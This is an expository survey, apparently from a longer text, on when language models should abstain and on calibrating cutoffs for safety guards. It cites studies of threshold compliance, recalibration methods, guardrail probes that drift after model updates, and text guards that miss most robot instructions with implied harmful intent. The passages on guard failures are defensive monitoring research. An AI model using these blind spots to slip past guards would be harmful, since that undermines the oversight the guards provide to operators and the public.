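Abstention means declining a question because the answer may be wrong. Researchers usually define the threshold t so that a system answers only when its probability of being correct exceeds t. With t = 0.9, the system abstains when the risk of error is 0.1 or more. An operator can state t in the prompt and let the model decide, or apply t to a confidence score outside the model. The second method has done better in tests so far, although it can fail when the questions change.

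### Scoring an abstention

The basic rule comes from C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A system should answer when its probability of being correct exceeds a threshold, and decline otherwise. The threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with declining. If the probabilities are right, no other rule makes fewer errors while declining the same share of cases.

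Most benchmarks for language models give zero for both abstentions and wrong answers, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", and proposed stating a threshold and the matching scores in each prompt. In the 2026 version of the proposal, published in *Nature*, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. An answer with probability c of being correct earns c on average, so the model should answer when c > t.

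Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t leaves the best choice unchanged. An abstention then earns 0, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. The 2025 version uses this form but misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. The average score is therefore

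coverage × accuracy + (1 − coverage) × t

A model that always abstains scores t, so

gain over always abstaining = coverage × (accuracy − t)

A model that answers 40% of questions with 80% accuracy gains 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.12 per question at t = 0.5. At t = 0.9, the same answers give 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.04, so the user would be better off with a model that never answered.

For a fixed set of candidate answers, the gain is the threshold loss from declining everything minus the threshold loss from the actual decisions. A plot of gain against t can therefore replace the loss curve. The penalty scale divides the gain by 1 − t, so a loss at t = 0.9 looks ten times as large.

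### Frontier models and stated thresholds

The *Nature* paper includes a case study of four frontier models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, quotes the scores on the penalty scale, and they convert to these gains:

| Model | Gain at t = 0.75 | Gain at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
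| Grok 4 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

All four models abstained more often as t rose, but each would have scored higher at both thresholds by never answering. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9 and a correct one gains 0.1. Gemini 3 Pro lost 0.15 per question on average, so it must have answered at least one question in six wrongly. These models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

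In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, with stated penalties from 0.1 to 100 points per error. The size of the penalty had almost no effect on how often the models declined to answer. Even at a penalty of 100, which corresponds to t = 0.99, they answered nearly every question. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

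On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the average gain at penalties of 10 or more was −0.52 for Gemini 3 Flash and −0.54 for GPT-5-mini. Applying the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards raised the gains to −0.17 and −0.09. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful confidence estimates but don't act on them. This benchmark provides only weak evidence that the estimates are useful, since every model's expected calibration error was above 0.47. When most answers are wrong, any rule that makes a model abstain more will raise its score. All ten models still did worse than if they had always abstained.

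In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each and told them to ask for help if their confidence was below a threshold, set between 0% and 100%. According to Moon, large models asked for help more often as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o already did so on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. The most likely of four options has a probability of at least 25%, so a model following the rule would have answered every question at that threshold.

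The prompt used with GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%. A model's abstention rate may therefore depend as much on the prompt's wording as on the threshold.

### Separating the wording from the threshold

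Moon varied the two separately. The main tests used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. For each model, Moon tested the version after supervised fine-tuning, the version after preference training, and the final release. Half of the 1,000 questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure.

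The basic prompt stated the rule from the *Nature* paper. A second version added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives abstention rates on the 500 questions that Moon used to compare wordings.

| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.75 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With line, t = 0.5 | With line, t = 0.75 | With line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
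| Average of 12 checkpoints | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 36% | 37% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Even when the prompt stated no rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. With the line, raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a stricter rule never justifies answering more.

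A rate of 93% at t = 0.5 leaves little room for an increase, but Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 started with much lower rates and rose by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Other changes of wording had larger effects. At t = 0.75, three restatements of the rule gave average abstention rates of 10%, 24% and 35%. A prompt that allowed "I don't know" without mentioning a threshold gave 55%.

Checking individual decisions is a stricter test. If a model declines a question at t = 0.5 because its estimated chance of being correct is below 0.5, it should also decline at 0.9. Without the extra line, the checkpoints answered some questions at a higher threshold that they had declined at a lower one. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the final OLMo 3. Moon acknowledges that the stated threshold might change a model's estimate, and that noise could cause some reversals.

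With the line, such reversals were rare. The constant abstention could then come from a model that applies the threshold but gives nearly all its answers a low chance of being right. For the final OLMo 3, this would mean estimates below 0.5 on 483 of the 500 questions, and only 32% of its answers to those questions were right. Abstention rates alone therefore can't show whether a model has poor estimates or fails to apply the threshold.

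On 50 questions, Moon showed each model its own answer, gave it a probability that the answer was correct, stated the rule and asked whether to answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, for example, a model that follows the rule answers at a threshold of 0.5 and abstains at 0.9. Moon measured how much the probability of answering fell between these thresholds, then subtracted the change in cases where the rule requires the same action at both. The resulting score is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

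A model that shifts gradually from abstaining to answering scores below 1 even if the shift is centred on the right threshold, but the centres were also wrong. As the threshold t rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the stated probability at which the final OLMo 3 was equally likely to answer or abstain rose only from 0.55 to 0.68. For Tulu 3, that probability fell. Tulu 3's decisions also depended about as much on its own assessment of the answer as on the probability in the prompt, so the test doesn't fully isolate how that model uses the threshold.

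Qwen3-14B did much better when given the probability, scoring 0.46 on 20 questions. But when it had to estimate the probability itself, its abstention rate barely changed with the threshold t, so success with a supplied probability doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the threshold in normal use.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

An operator can apply the threshold outside the model instead of relying on the model to do it. Moon first told each model never to abstain, then asked it in a new conversation whether its answer was correct. The probability that the model replies "True" is a confidence score called P(True). Moon recalibrated this score with isotonic regression, which keeps the order of the scores, and released an answer only if the result exceeded t. Under this rule, coverage cannot rise as t rises.

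The table compares this external threshold with the "I abstain" line, with results averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The last column gives the gain from releasing every correct answer and no wrong ones.

| t | Coverage and accuracy, line | Gain, line | Coverage and accuracy, external threshold | Gain, external threshold | Gain, perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7%, 82% | 0.025 | 46%, 71% | 0.092 | 0.237 |
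| 0.75 | 9%, 84% | 0.008 | 17%, 82% | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8%, 81% | −0.005 | 4%, 89% | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The external threshold was clearly better at t = 0.5, where it helped all 12 checkpoints. At 0.75, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.004 to 0.010. At 0.9, it ran from 0.001 to 0.011, but neither method did much better than never answering. When both methods answered the same number of questions, P(True) was not clearly better than the line at choosing which ones to answer. The external threshold's advantage at t = 0.5 therefore probably comes from answering more questions.

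These results depend on labels from the same datasets as the test questions. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA at t = 0.75, the system answered 29% of questions with a gain of −0.066, so only about 52% of its answers were correct. The "I abstain" line had a gain of 0.005 on the same questions. When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line by 0.104 at t = 0.5. The number of labels also matters. With the final OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, the external threshold did worse than always abstaining when Moon used 100 labels, but better with 200.

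Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested whether a trained selector can choose answers better than a simpler filter based on P(True). They applied both methods to the same candidate answers from Qwen3-14B. To build the selector, they trained additional weights for the model on 8,000 question–answer pairs to predict whether each answer was correct. They calibrated both methods on the same 500 TriviaQA questions.

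On 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, the selector had a gain of 0.077 at t = 0.65, compared with 0.048 for the filter. At t = 0.85, the selector's gain was 0.008, while the filter released only two answers and had a gain close to zero. Averaged over both thresholds, the selector's coverage was 31%, compared with 20% for the filter, and 14.5% of its released answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. Adding the selector's 8,000 labels to the filter's calibration data made no difference, so the improvement came from a better score.

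Both methods did poorly on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. The experimenters kept the calibration from TriviaQA, as an operator without new labels would have to. At t = 0.65, the filter had a gain of −0.060 and the selector −0.016. At t = 0.85, the filter's gain of −0.002 was slightly better than the selector's −0.008, but only because the filter released just one answer, which was wrong.

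The next table gives the gain at six thresholds on a smaller set of 200 questions from each dataset. The first four columns of results are for TriviaQA.

| t | Threshold in prompt | After reinforcement learning | Calibrated filter | Selector | Selector, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.033 | 0.039 | 0.081 | 0.109 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | −0.075 | 0.026 | 0.049 | 0.088 | −0.010 |
| 0.75 | −0.150 | −0.008 | 0.019 | 0.047 | −0.010 |
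| 0.85 | −0.230 | −0.033 | 0.001 | 0.015 | −0.009 |
| 0.90 | −0.250 | −0.037 | 0 | 0.009 | −0.006 |
| 0.95 | −0.288 | −0.048 | 0 | 0.001 | −0.003 |

When the prompt stated the threshold, the untrained model answered 78% of TriviaQA questions at t = 0.60 and 75% at t = 0.95. This agrees with Moon's finding that stating the threshold has little effect. The selector had a positive gain at every threshold on TriviaQA, but on NQ-Open an operator would usually have done better by never answering.

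Strict grading may account for part of the losses, because the automatic grader accepted only exact matches with listed answers. A review of 150 outputs found 40 correct answers that the grader had marked wrong. Correcting these grades raised the selector's average gain on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004 and left its advantage over the filter on TriviaQA at 0.018.

### Training the model to follow the threshold

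Moon also used 2,276 TriviaQA questions to train the final OLMo 3 to decide for itself whether to answer. Each training example stated a threshold t of 0.5 or 0.9, and the target was to answer only if recalibrated P(True) exceeded it. The trained model answered 31% of the test questions at t = 0.5, 4% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.75. But it answered only 17% at t = 0.3, a more lenient threshold that was not used in training.

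Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at t = 0.75 also eliminated most of its abstention, raising coverage from 1% to more than 92%. A second version, trained with four thresholds, did better. Its coverage fell from 64% at t = 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and reversals almost disappeared. It had positive gains at the untrained thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, but not at 0.75. With the same added instruction, this version also answered most questions (93%).

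This version still failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance. The test required the model's decisions at each untrained threshold to match the external rule at that threshold better than the rule at the neighbouring trained thresholds, and they never did. The test may be too strict a measure of compliance, because a model could follow t using estimates that differ from recalibrated P(True).

Training the model to give better confidence estimates worked poorly on OLMo 3. Two of three training runs produced a model that stated 29% confidence for nearly every answer, so any threshold would accept or decline almost all of them together. Both kinds of training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, with gains of about 0.02 at t = 0.75, although Moon ran each only once.

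Terven and colleagues explain a more basic difficulty with reinforcement learning. The model learns about the threshold, t, only when it abstains in some of its sampled responses to a question and answers in others. Their reward is 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. For each question, the training method samples several responses and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. If all the responses are answers, t lowers every reward by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

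They tried four versions of this training, varying the number of responses compared, the mix of thresholds and whether the reward depended on t. Results differed so much between the three runs of each version that no change had a clear effect. An operator with one fixed threshold may have an easier task. Moon cites experiments by Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in which models trained for a single penalty beat an external threshold when the penalty was high.

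### What abstention rates and risk–coverage curves miss

A model can abstain often and still make very poor decisions. On 200 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA, the final OLMo 3 abstained on 88% at t = 0.75, and all 24 of its answers were wrong. A positive gain doesn't prove that a model complies with the threshold either. OLMo 2 32B had a gain of about 0.08 at t = 0.75 because it was right on about 88% of the questions it answered. But it abstained at nearly the same rate at every threshold, and with that accuracy its gain would be slightly negative at t = 0.9.

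Many evaluations of abstention report a risk–coverage curve. To draw one, the evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and plots the error rate among the answers kept against coverage, the share of questions answered. A smaller area under the curve means the confidence scores better separate right answers from wrong ones. Evaluators can use the curve to judge what an external threshold could achieve, since the best gain at t is the largest value of coverage × (1 − error rate − t) along it.

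Like AUROC, the risk–coverage curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether the system stops answering at the right point. Terven and colleagues tested a filter whose curve was the same before and after calibration, because calibration left the ranking of its answers unchanged. Yet on TriviaQA, calibration raised the average gain at the two main thresholds from −0.075 to 0.024 and cut the share of answers released from 71% to 20%. Similarly, of the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested on Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Flash had the best area under a related curve but lost heavily because it kept answering.

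Some evaluators choose a threshold by limiting the error rate. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) reports what share of decisions a model can make with a guarantee, at 90% confidence, that at most 5% of them are wrong. On CLINC-150, which tests whether a model recognises what a user wants, one hosted model could make 53% of the decisions. Gemma-4-31B could make 51% using its stated probabilities but none using its token probabilities, which were clustered near 1.

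Such a guarantee applies to answers on average, whereas Chow's rule applies to each one. Suppose a system gives 100 answers that are each 99% likely to be correct and 10 that are each 60% likely. The expected error rate is 5/110, or 4.5%, which meets the limit. At t = 0.9, answering the first group gains 100 × 0.09 = 9 points and answering the second loses 10 × 0.30 = 3, so the system should withhold the second group. Meeting the limit is also weak evidence that a system will handle unfamiliar questions well. The hosted model accepted 31% of requests outside its scope at a cutoff that kept errors near 5% on requests it was meant to handle.

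### What an evaluation should report

Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers. In practice, this requires running the same questions at several thresholds and publishing:

- **Coverage, accuracy and gain at each threshold.** Always abstaining has a gain of zero, and always answering has a gain of accuracy − t, so readers can see whether the model's decisions help.
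- **The share of questions with reversals.** The evaluator should also repeat each prompt to measure noise. With random sampling, the final OLMo 3 made the same decision in all five repetitions on only 45% of questions.
- **Accuracy on the answers that each increase in t removes.** If the confidence scores are calibrated, answers released at 0.75 but withheld at 0.85 should be right between 75% and 85% of the time. For the selector that Terven and colleagues trained, the published figures imply 84% on TriviaQA but only 66% on NQ-Open.
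- **Results with other wordings.** A short instruction about style should not change which questions the model answers.
- **A comparison with an external threshold.** The evaluator should compare both at the same coverage as well as at the same t, and calibrate the external threshold on data separate from the test questions.
- **The definition of an abstention.** For one reasoning model in Moon's tests, a language-model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence counted 1%.

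## Repairing the score or moving the threshold

An operator who finds excess loss at a threshold can recalibrate the score, move the threshold or train a better classifier. Recalibrating the score or moving the threshold works when a score is wrong for every request that receives it, but is not enough when requests with very different risks share a score.

### Finding the cause of the loss

Suppose the 600 requests in the middle group of the three-group example are in two languages, and that 34% of the 200 requests in one language are harmful, as are 1% of the 400 in the other. The total is still 72 harmful requests, or 12%. With the original score of 0.02, the homework helper answers all 600 and has a loss of 68.4. With the recalibrated score of 0.12, it refuses all 600 and has a loss of 26.4. A classifier that could tell the languages apart would let the helper refuse the 200 and answer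 the 400, for a loss of 132 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.95 = 10.4.

In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) divide avoidable loss into these two parts. The fall from 68.4 to 26.4 is the regret due to miscalibration, which is the same as the excess loss. The fall from 26.4 to 10.4 is the regret due to grouping loss, which they define as the variance of the true risks among cases with the same score. Grouping loss also affected the nurses in the earlier example, whose harmless requests had the same score as riskier ones.

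The part of the regret that comes from miscalibration is easy to estimate. If the true rate at some score is c and the gate takes the wrong action there, each request with that score adds |c − t| to the regret. If the gate takes the right action, those requests add nothing, however far the score is from c.

The grouping part is harder, because nobody knows the true risk of a single request. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore derive bounds from the variance V. The regret per request is at most

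½ × (√(V + (c − t)²) − |c − t|)

and at least V − (1 − c)(c − t) when c is above t, or V − c(t − c) when it is below. If the lower bound is negative, zero replaces it. When c = t, the regret lies between V and ½√V, so any variation in risk causes some loss. Far from the threshold, the same variation may cause none, because all the requests may still belong on the same side.

In the two-language example, V is 0.0242, and the bounds for the 600 requests are 0 and 30.2. These bounds are not much help, since the group's whole loss after recalibration is only 26.4. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the midpoint as their estimate, which would be 15.1 here, close to the actual regret of 16.0. To estimate V, they divide the cases with similar scores into regions of similar inputs and compare the rates between regions. This misses any variation within a region, so it tends to underestimate V.

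They tested the estimates on hate-speech detection, using six pretrained models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. The estimated regret from miscalibration explained 88% of the variation in how much recalibration with isotonic regression improved decisions. ECE predicted this improvement very poorly. The estimated grouping regret explained about half of the variation in the gain from further training beyond that from recalibration, while ECE, the Brier score and AUROC each explained at most a tenth.

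Isotonic regression also improved decisions more than the four other recalibration methods tested, and it was at least ten times as fast. A better recalibration method therefore seems unlikely to add much. Fine-tuning the model's last layer improved decisions more, and so did training a new classifier on the inputs and the old scores, although one version of that classifier took ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Recalibrating separately within each region takes less computation than these two methods, but the gains are smaller. In the example, it would give the two languages scores of 0.34 and 0.01.

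### Three ways to recalibrate

Temperature scaling divides the log odds of each score by a constant T, its only adjustable number. The operator usually chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled cases.

Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by a number a and adds a number b. The operator typically fits both with logistic regression. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0, and the base-rate correction described earlier is the case with a = 1.

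Isotonic regression assumes only that the true rate never falls as the score rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm described earlier fits it by replacing each score with the observed rate in a block of neighbouring cases.

The table applies these methods to the three-group example. The fitted versions use the exact true rates, as if the operator had unlimited labels.

| Method | 0.01 becomes | 0.02 becomes | 0.90 becomes | Loss at t = 0.05 |
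|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.900 | 155.9 |
| Temperature of 2 | 0.091 | 0.125 | 0.750 | 473.9 |
| Temperature of 1.4 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.828 | 113.9 |
| Fitted temperature, 1.09 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.882 | 155.9 |
| Fitted Platt scaling | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.914 | 155.9 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.010 | 0.120 | 0.900 | 113.9 |

Temperature scaling can change decisions at any threshold except 0.5. A temperature of 2 raises the middle group's score to 0.125, close to its true rate of 0.12, but it also raises the safest group's score from 0.01 to 0.091. As a result, the helper refuses everything and its loss triples.

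Fitting the temperature to these data gives about 1.09 rather than 2, because the 9,000 safe requests already have the right score and outweigh the 600 requests that don't. At 1.09, the middle group's score is 0.028, so the helper still answers requests it should refuse. Fitted Platt scaling has the same problem.

A temperature of 1.4 happens to put the helper's threshold between the two groups. But a user with a threshold of 0.03 would then refuse everything, raising their loss from 158.3 to 284.3. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it can correct the scores when every score is too extreme or every score is too moderate, but it cannot raise 0.02 to 0.12 while leaving 0.01 unchanged. Isotonic regression can, so it helps every user whom the faulty score harmed, but it cannot correct scores that rank requests in the wrong order.

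Rossellini and colleagues prove a guarantee for isotonic regression that holds for any distribution of scores and outcomes. With n labelled cases, the cutoff calibration error of the recalibrated score is at most about 35/√n, with 95% probability. This bound is too loose for practical use, since even 10,000 labels only guarantee an error of at most 0.35, but it does show that the error shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate.

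Platt scaling lacks the guarantee that isotonic regression has. Rossellini and colleagues give an example with four equally common scores (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1) in which the recalibrated score remains wrong even with unlimited data, because the true rates don't follow the S-shaped curve that Platt scaling fits. They also propose a modified version that has the guarantee. With few labels, ordinary Platt scaling may still be the better choice, because it fits only two parameters and so is less likely to fit chance patterns than isotonic regression, which can divide the scores into many small blocks.

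### Building the costs into the score

Some recalibration methods account for how bad each kind of error is. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* (Yang and Bi, 2025) replaces ECE with an expected calibration cost, which multiplies each gap between score and true rate by one factor if the score is too high and another if it is too low. In the paper's example, a cancer classifier with an ECE of 0.0675 has an expected calibration cost of 0.1275 if underestimating the risk is five times as bad as overestimating it.

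Adapted versions of temperature and Platt scaling search for the parameters that minimise the calibration cost. A third method, MetaCal, resamples the data many times to estimate the lowest-cost score for each case, then trains a model to predict those scores. All three generally reduced the calibration cost on public datasets, and MetaCal's results varied least.

This measure accounts for the direction of an error but, like ECE, ignores where on the scale the error lies, so it also penalises errors that change none of the user's decisions. It may also count the harm of a miss twice. When the true rate is uncertain and underestimates count five times as much as overestimates, the score with the lowest expected penalty is the 83rd percentile of the plausible rates, which is usually above their average. The helper's threshold of 0.05 already reflects how bad a miss is, so applying it to a score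 raised for the same reason would make the gate too strict. A supplier with many users has another reason to avoid such scores, because a security firm with a threshold of 0.9 needs no extra caution about misses. Yang and Bi do say that their problem differs from choosing between two actions. Their methods suit cases where people read the probability itself, such as when a patient learns their risk of a heart attack.

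### Tuning the cutoff on labelled data

An operator can leave the scores alone and move the cutoff. With labelled data, the operator computes the threshold loss at every possible cutoff and chooses the one with the lowest loss. The helper's loss is 155.9 if it refuses only scores of 0.90, 113.9 if it also refuses scores of 0.02, and 473.9 if it refuses everything. Its best cutoff is 0.02, although its threshold t is still 0.05.

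Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving the threshold works as well as recalibration whenever the true rate never falls as the score rises. The best cutoff is the score at which the true rate reaches t. They consider the two repairs equally demanding because both require estimating the true rates. That seems too pessimistic for a single user, who only needs to know where the rate crosses one value and can use nearly all the labels near that point.

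Recalibration is better when several users share a score, because one repair fixes it for all of them and also corrects their forecasts of the loss. With a cutoff of 0.02 on the original score, the helper takes the right actions but still predicts 12 harmful requests in the middle group instead of 72. Moving the cutoff is more practical for an operator who buys scores from a supplier and uses only one threshold.

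### Choosing a cutoff without labels

Before any labels exist, an operator may be willing to assume that no score is wrong by more than some amount α. Rothblum and Yona propose choosing the cutoff that minimises the worst-case regret under that assumption. The worst case is a classifier that gives every request the same score, which makes the rule fairly easy to derive.

Suppose the cutoff is j. Just below it, the gate answers requests whose true rate could be as high as j + α, so the regret from answering could reach j + α − t. At the cutoff, the gate refuses requests whose true rate could be as low as j − α, or zero if that is negative. If j is at most α, the true rate could be zero and the regret from refusing could reach t. Setting the two regrets equal gives

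j = 2t − α

For the helper, t = 0.05. Suppose α = 0.06. With the cutoff at 0.05, answering could cause a regret of up to 0.06 and refusing a regret of up to 0.05. Lowering the cutoff to 2 × 0.05 − 0.06 = 0.04 makes both maximums 0.05. The helper should therefore refuse a request with a score of 0.04, which it would answer if it trusted the score completely.

The formula applies when α is between t and 2t. If α is smaller than t, the cutoff stays at t, and if α is larger than 2t, the gate should refuse everything. For thresholds near 1, the rule works symmetrically in the other direction and makes the gate answer more. The chatbot's threshold is 0.2, so its cutoff would stay the same unless errors above 0.2 were expected.

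The three-group example shows how crude the rule can be. The largest error there is 0.10, exactly twice the helper's threshold, so under the rule the helper refuses everything and its loss rises to 473.9. Rothblum and Yona also derive a rule for cases where a bound on ECE is known. It leaves the cutoff at t whenever the bound is below t. The ECE here is 0.006, so this rule would leave the loss at 155.9. With labels, the helper would have found the best cutoff, 0.02.

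They tested both rules on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries, using a model that predicted death within six months. When the model was already well calibrated, the rule based on ECE gave a small benefit on average, while the rule based on the largest error often did harm. Cautious cutoffs helped when the model had little training data, but assuming a high error made decisions worse once the model had more data.

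The rule helped more for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen. The model was much less well calibrated for them, and at some thresholds using it was worse than using no model. A cutoff based on an assumed ECE of 0.2 removed nearly all of that harm. It therefore makes sense to use such a rule for an unfamiliar group until the operator has labels from that group.

### How model updates undo a repair

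Some guards are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. Updating the model changes those activations. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (November 2026) measured how this affects probes in 18 tests on public model updates. In each test, the experimenters set the cutoff so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and cutoff to the updated model.

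The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the tests and fell by more than half in another. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions. The probe's AUROC, which measures ranking, fell by only 0.0058, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

Updates from a base model to an instruction-following one usually caused large changes. Most later updates did not, but the two sets of tests also used different input formats. The kind of training seems to matter too. After 25 steps of fine-tuning on a safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions.

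The experimenters judge an update by how much it changes the false-positive rate. The next table converts two of their results into threshold losses per 10,000 requests, assuming 5% are harmful.

| Mistral-7B update | False-positive rate | Recall | Loss at t = 0.05 | Loss at t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to instruction-following, before | 1.0% | 39.6% | 292 | 261 |
| After, same cutoff | 15.1% | 79.1% | 171 | 371 |
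| After, new cutoff at 1% | 1.0% | 35.1% | 313 | 279 |
| Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, before | 1.0% | 73.8% | 129 | 124 |
| After, same cutoff | 0.06% | 36.5% | 302 | 255 |

The first update raises the chatbot's loss by 42% but lowers the helper's by about the same proportion, because the helper's cutoff was already too lenient. Using stored harmless prompts to reset the cutoff brings the false-positive rate back to 1% without new labels. This helps the chatbot but nearly doubles the helper's loss. An operator should therefore use a new loss curve to choose the cutoff after an update, rather than just restore the old false-positive rate. The second update at least doubles the loss for both users, because the probe now misses most harmful prompts.

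Stored prompts can still show when an update has changed the false-positive rate substantially. The operator keeps the harmless prompts used to set the cutoff, scores them again after the update and counts how many reach the cutoff. Across 156 combinations of update and model layer, this method detected 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half, and it raised a false alarm in 11% of the others. Checking for a drop in AUROC detected 2% of the same cases. The operator also needs stored harmful prompts to measure how recall has changed.

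### New kinds of input

A cutoff can also fail when the model stays the same but the requests change, as when a confidence filter calibrated on TriviaQA let through too many wrong answers on PopQA. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested three text guards on instructions for a simulated kitchen robot. The tasks were ordinary, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl, but the instructions gave a harmful reason, such as making a dog sick. Each guard's cutoff allowed it to flag 1% of harmless chat prompts.

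The guards flagged 92% to 98% of instructions that stated the harm explicitly, but at most 6% of those that only implied it. People recognised the intent in 82% of the instructions with implied harm. One of the robot models completed the task without a warning in 87% to 95% of its runs with these instructions.

Moving the cutoff solved only part of the problem. When Karne and Balaji used harmless robot instructions to set it at a false-positive rate of 1% to 3%, the guards still missed 50% to 90% of these harmful runs. Most guards had to flag about 10% of harmless instructions to miss fewer than half. If the two kinds of error are weighed as they were for the helper, a guard that stops half of the harm and flags 10% of harmless instructions would be better than no guard when more than about 1% of instructions are harmful. A larger improvement would need a score that better separates harmful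 from harmless instructions. The test covered only five tasks and 51 harmful reasons, so the exact rates may not apply to other robots.

Training on several kinds of input can help a guard's calibration carry over from one kind to another. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, responses, conversations and AI agent logs. They trained a small guard on all the versions and penalised it when its confidence in one version didn't match its reliability on the others, with a heavier penalty for overconfidence.

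On three benchmarks with unfamiliar log formats or safety policies, the guard had an average ECE of 0.079 with the penalty and 0.300 without it. Temperature scaling fitted on the training formats reduced the 0.300 only to 0.185. This agrees with the earlier tests of guard models, in which temperature scaling worked better on data similar to what it was fitted on.

The guard can also send uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model. With the penalty, it decided 73% to 78% of cases without referral, compared with 34% to 42% without the penalty. Pham and colleagues present this as a benefit, but the version without the penalty had a higher F1 on the cases it decided. The better version depends on the price of a review and the harm of an error, so an operator would need to compute each version's total loss from errors and reviews.

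### Checking what a repair changes

Recalibration can change many decisions at once. In *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) recalibrated a classifier that scores whether generated images show a sensitive subject, such as nudity or a real person. They counted how often the old and new scores led to different actions. In six sets of 192 images, isotonic regression changed an average of 5% to 10% of actions across thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, and up to 16.9% at a single threshold. Platt scaling changed fewer actions.

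These figures measure only disagreement. The new scores had a lower ECE and Brier score in all six sets, but Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the changed actions were better. An operator can find out by labelling a sample of those cases, because the difference in loss between two gates depends only on the requests they treat differently. For the homework helper, labelling 200 requests from the middle group would estimate the saving with a standard error of about 14, compared with 21 from labelling 1,400 random requests.

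### When to recheck the loss curve

None of these studies shows how often a gate needs checking, so the weekly and quarterly intervals in the table are only a starting point. Operators of busy services or services with dangerous subject matter should check more often. Before each check, the operator should decide how large an excess loss would justify a repair, since a small sample will nearly always suggest some change to the cutoff.

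| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Label a sample of real traffic, with extra cases near the thresholds in use. Draw the loss curve, choose the repair on half of the labels and test it on the other half. |
| Before any update to the guard, its prompt or a model whose activations it reads | Score the stored harmless and harmful prompts again. Compare the loss at each user's threshold before and after. |
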